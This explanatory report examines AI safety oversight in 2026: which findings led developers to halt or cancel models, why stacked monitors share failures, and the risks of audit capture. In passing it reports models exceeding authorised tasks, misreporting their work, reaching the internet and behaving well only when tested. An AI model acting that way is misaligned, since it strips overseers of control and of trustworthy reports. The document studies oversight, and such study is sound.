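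Less than a month later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for going beyond its authorised tasks. A bad result on staying within authorised tasks did not by itself decide whether OpenAI released either model. OpenAI could argue that UK AISI's test was artificial and left out the classifiers, whereas the faults in GPT-6.1 would have affected ordinary customers. OpenAI's own staff had found those faults.

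### Who found the problem and who decided

| Case | Who found the problem | Who decided | Duty to act | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Anthropic | None | Public release | About two months until Fable 5 | Stronger safeguards on a newer model |
| Fable 5 | Amazon researchers | Commerce Department | Government order, on doubtful legal grounds | All use | 12 June to 1 July | A new filter and the lifting of the order |
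| Anthropic's hacking tests | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic | None known | Internal and external tests | From 23 July; end date unclear | New isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic's training exercises | Anthropic | Anthropic | None known | Higher-risk exercises | Several weeks; longer for some | A new filter and reviews |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Hugging Face and OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's framework, for Astra | Training of its latest models | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | New security requirements |
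| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's framework | Public access to advanced hacking functions | Since release on 3 September | No general end announced |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI | None known | Training, tests and tool use | 11 days | Repairs and no internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | None known | Release | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it |

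Developers' own findings led to most of the stops. The outside findings that mattered came from Amazon and Hugging Face, neither of which was working as a hired evaluator, and from OpenAI's disclosure to the whole industry. No finding by METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio or UK AISI is publicly known to have blocked a release by itself. Late access may be part of the reason, since an evaluator with a few days before launch can more easily get a safeguard changed than a launch cancelled. Some of their influence may also be confidential.

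Developers limited releases before the models concerned had caused any known harm. The halts in July and August came after real break-ins, and the September pause came after an agent had reached the internet. Developers have long required approval for public release, but they let training and testing run until something went wrong. OpenAI has begun to change this by requiring models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them.

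### Voluntary stops under competition

The voluntary pauses ended when the companies said they had met their own conditions, and no company is known to have ended one early because a rival was catching up. But the companies had little incentive to do so. A pause of two weeks or 11 days barely reduces a company's lead, and a company that withholds some hacking functions can still sell the rest of the model.

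OpenAI and Anthropic also did not pause together. OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions made slowing down unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training and tests after the July incidents. A pause that competitors don't know about gives them no reason to pause too. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to look careful and to keep releasing products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

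Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping" in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes him inviting Altman to join the request if Altman meant what he said about slowing down.

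### Whether the tests caused the stops

A company that stops after a bad test result may have stopped for another reason. In August OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. But its first restrictions followed the attack in July, before it announced the evidence about Astra, and in September it described the two-week pause as a response to the attack. The evaluation of Astra may well explain the stricter rules for that model but not the whole pause.

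Commercial reasons are just as hard to rule out. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so OpenAI might have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had cared only about sales. Knowing whether the tests made the difference would require knowing what OpenAI would have done if the results had been good.

The evidence that a finding made a company stop an activity is stronger when the company stops soon after the finding, stops only that activity, and gives something up by stopping. Anthropic's February rollback fits well because it discarded three days of training on the run that had gone wrong. Anthropic's halt to hacking tests on the day it found suspicious records also fits well. The decision to withhold Mythos Preview fits less well, since limiting access can also suit a company short of computing power.

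It would be easier to check whether a finding changed a company's decision if the company had set a rule before the test. If OpenAI published every result of the new evaluation it runs before using a model internally, along with what it did next, outsiders could see whether models that fail really stay out of use. At present they hear mostly about findings that led a company to stop, because companies have little reason to announce that they saw a worrying result and continued.

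## Whether more layers make up for one another's failures

Every layer of testing and monitoring misses some dangers, and since 2023 developers and governments have usually responded to a failure by adding another layer. The argument for this is that different layers miss different things, so several imperfect layers together could miss very little. A test before release may miss a behaviour that appears only in long tasks, but a monitor on live use could catch it, and an auditor might notice if the monitor was off.

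Engineers call the use of several layers of protection defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists versions of it in nuclear power, chemical plants and aviation, where people know it as the Swiss cheese model. Each layer is like a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The paper stresses that the layers should be independent, but in AI oversight they often aren't.

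### Three layers that each miss a fifth

If n layers each miss a dangerous event with probability p, and they fail independently, the chance that they all miss it is:

P(all miss) = p^n

If three independent layers each miss 20% of events, all three will miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of them, or 8 in 1,000. The figure falls quickly as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which stacked safety techniques, assumed to be independent, have a one in ten billion chance of all failing. Ten techniques that each failed one time in ten would give that result.

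The calculation goes wrong if one cause can defeat several layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If two pumps share a power supply, a power cut stops both, so the second pump doesn't protect against power cuts. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of such failures and date its first guideline to 1975.

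The usual way to include them is the beta-factor model. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto model because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. The model splits each layer's failures in two. A share β comes from causes that strike every layer at once, and the rest strike each layer separately. The chance that all layers miss an event is then about:

P(all miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

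The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers cases where every layer fails for its own reasons. In a hypothetical case with three layers, p = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the chance that all three fail is 0.06 + 0.14³, or about 6.3%. That is nearly eight times the 0.8% for independent layers.

| Number of layers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 30% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
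| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 6.04% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 6.0% |

Adding layers can't bring the result below βp, which is 6% here. A fourth layer barely helps, but halving the shared part to β = 0.15 would reduce the three-layer figure to 3.5%. The simplest version of the model, in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, leaves out the second term, which with three layers would change the answer only from 6.3% to 6%.

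A much smaller β can still matter when the parts are reliable. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives the example of a pair of redundant computer disks, where 8% of failures have a shared cause. The chance that the pair fails within a year is 0.0016, but it would be calculated as 0.0003 if the shared causes were ignored.

The model is crude, since a shared cause may weaken some layers without defeating them all. Layers can also fail together without any shared fault, because some events are hard for anyone to recognise. Suppose a fifth of events are hard, and each layer misses 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Each layer still misses 20% overall, but three layers together miss about 10% of events, nearly all of them hard.

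### What the layers have in common

Many layers depend on evidence from the developer. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards of its GPT-5.5 model and that its own external testing had confirmed the fix. UK AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute's testing therefore did not add a second layer of checking on whether the fix worked.

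UK AISI and CAISI design and run their own tests, so *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) goes too far in saying that safety claims for AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. But both bodies still depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model.

Outsiders also depend on the industry for computing power. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that academics rely on partnerships with companies to use it. She argues that this dependence influences which questions academics ask. If so, several outside groups could leave the same awkward question unexamined.

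Evaluation awareness can affect many layers too. A model that recognises when it is being tested might behave well for the developer's own staff, a government institute and a nonprofit, and all three clean results would then have the same cause.

A shared contractor can spread a mistake in the same way. MINT Lab's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) attributes the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July to one outside company's test environment. If several developers used the same environment, one wrong setting could expose all of them. There are also few evaluators. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a danger its methods miss could go unnoticed at both.

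Some layers can't work until others are in place. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules, which includes obligations such as risk evaluations, transparency reports and third-party audits. The institute considers these a sequence, with prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state. For example, if nobody has agreed on how to measure a risk, an auditor has little to check a company's measurements against.

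Developers and evaluators can remove some shared causes of failure. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts prevents a developer from preparing its model for them, deliberately or by accident, but the evaluator still has to trust that it is testing the right model.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

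Developers use language models to monitor other models, and evaluators use them to grade answers and read long records. In the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, one of the models under investigation did much of the reading. The protection a second model adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. The researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Looking only at these questions matters because two good models agree on most questions by both being right. If the models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time on questions with four options.

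The models' errors were correlated. The correlation was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and it was also higher between models that were individually more accurate. Two other ways of measuring agreement gave similar results. Bradley's earlier *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) also found that wrong answers were systematically correlated across models, and used the pattern to sort the models into groups.

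Some of this agreement may come from the questions. The 2025 study treats all wrong answers alike, but the more accurate models may choose the same one because it is nearly right. Shared errors are still a problem for oversight, because a second model that makes the same error will approve the first model's answer.

A better monitor may therefore help less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a developer replaces two monitors that each miss 20% of events with two that each miss 10%. If they failed independently, the share of events that both miss would fall from 4% to 1%. If the better monitors were also more alike, so that β rose from 0.3 to 0.6, that share would fall only from 8.0% to 6.2%.

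Errors on multiple-choice questions can't be used to estimate β for real monitors, because spotting an agent's misbehaviour is a different task. A developer could estimate it by running two monitors on the same 1,000 staged events. If each missed 200, both would miss about 40 of the same events if their failures were independent, and about 80 if β were 0.3. Developers could publish the number of shared misses without revealing what the monitors look for.

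### A third detector or someone who acts

Outside tests, audits, incident reports and most monitors help detect problems. Far fewer layers can act on them, as a filter does when it blocks an answer, or as a manager can by halting a run or an official by ordering a model off the market. To stop harm, the layers together must cover the place where it arises, recognize it and act in time, so adding detectors can't make up for a lack of action.

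Suppose monitoring covers every dangerous event and any action comes in time. One detector recognises 80% of events, but staff act on only 10% of its warnings, so they stop 80 events in 1,000. Adding two more detectors that each recognise 80%, even if all three miss events independently, would raise recognition to 99.2% but the number stopped only to 99. With the single detector, staff would stop 400 if they acted on half its warnings. If they acted on none, adding detectors would stop nothing as long as the new warnings went to the same people and got the same response.

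OpenAI was in roughly this position on 27 June 2026, when its staff let the evaluation continue despite an alert. A third alarm might have made them reconsider, because independent warnings are more convincing together, but it would have gone to the same company.

An extra detector is much more useful when it warns someone else who can act, as Hugging Face's monitoring did in July. If a developer acts on half of all warnings and a regulator acts on half of those the developer ignores, three quarters of the warnings lead to action. But the regulator has to receive the warnings the developer ignores, so a regulator that relies on the developer to report them may add very little.

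National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers in the White House accord. Three of them mainly help detect problems: the company's own monitoring, an internal team that checks the controls, and the outside auditor. The fourth, a board committee, adds pressure to act, but it belongs to the same company and depends on reports from the other layers. If the board and management agree to accept a risk, the accord gives no outsider the power to overrule them.

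The US government did overrule a developer in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that informal negotiations ended both this restriction and one on OpenAI's next model. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. The government's power to act was separate from the developer's, but its use depended on the judgement of a single administration.

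### False assurance and protected incumbents

Outside evaluation could make things worse if it leads people to trust a company more than the findings justify. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

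Miranda Bogen, one of the paper's three authors, had described the mechanism a year earlier in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025). Bogen argued that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores the real risks. A company can say it has passed an audit without making clear that the auditor looked at only one narrow measure.

Passing an assessment may be only weak evidence that a developer's safeguards are sound. Suppose one developer in five has seriously flawed safeguards, and an assessment passes 95% of the sound developers and 80% of the flawed ones. A developer that passes still has about a 17% chance of being flawed, compared with 20% before the assessment. The assessment will do harm if officials treat the pass as proof and drop other precautions.

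Secrecy makes this worse. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the White House's testing arrangement is by invitation and its results are unpublished, so the public can't tell what the government examined. It asks what would happen if a company made a false safety claim and still got the government's approval. Confidential testing can still lead a developer to fix a flaw, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent did, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust the finished product.

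The second worry is regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over their regulators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's paper also warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that keep competitors out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). It adds that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

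Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, makes the economic argument that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up. For instance, a $5 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The piece also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in the United States in 40 years. That example shows the risk of letting an agency control who may enter a market, but it is little evidence about the effects of safety checks on companies already in it.

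The main audit rules avoid much of the fixed-cost problem by exempting small developers. Illinois will require audits only of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would use licensed verification organisations only for the largest companies.

A shortage of assessors is harder to dismiss. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* argues that if only a few organisations qualify, a growing company could run out of money while waiting for an assessment. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, study the market's capacity, barriers to entry and independence every year. Too few assessors would also mean more shared failures, because one flawed method would affect much of the industry.

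Critics disagree about what should replace auditors chosen by developers. Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, because insurers lose their own money when they misjudge a risk and so have a reason to be strict. Insurers could also gain some power to act if a developer couldn't operate without cover. But according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and independent verification could provide one. If so, insurers may still need the evaluators that insurance is meant to replace.

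### What outside findings can still change

The best reply to the charge of false assurance is that outsiders can publish unwelcome evidence, as METR did when it warned of possible rogue deployments inside four developers. A company also has less room to present a report as a certificate of safety when the evaluator states in it what they could not check.

Findings can put pressure on a developer even when they aren't binding, because customers, investors and employees may read them. The pressure is strongest when the finding is public and the company has something to lose. It is weak when only the company's own staff could see the danger, or when every competitor has the same fault.

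Bogen doubts that such pressure is enough. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she said in an interview quoted by Broadband Breakfast. She cited the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. National Law Review also compares AI audits with those in finance, where companies routinely rely on independent testing because management should not be the only judge of its own controls. The White House accord adopts that principle but includes no way to enforce it.

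Evaluations can also give lawmakers facts and working methods. AVERI, the research institute that developed the four assurance levels for AI audits, endorsed the Illinois bill before it became law in July 2026. The law will require developers to publish summaries of their audits from 2028. Legislators could draw on AVERI's detailed account of what an audit needs, though the endorsement doesn't prove that the institute's research led to the law.

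California is still working out its rules for AI evaluators. State law requires it to certify verification organisations by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both of the state's new auditor laws, warned about evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess. Standards could limit that conflict of interest, but someone would still need the power to enforce evaluators' findings.
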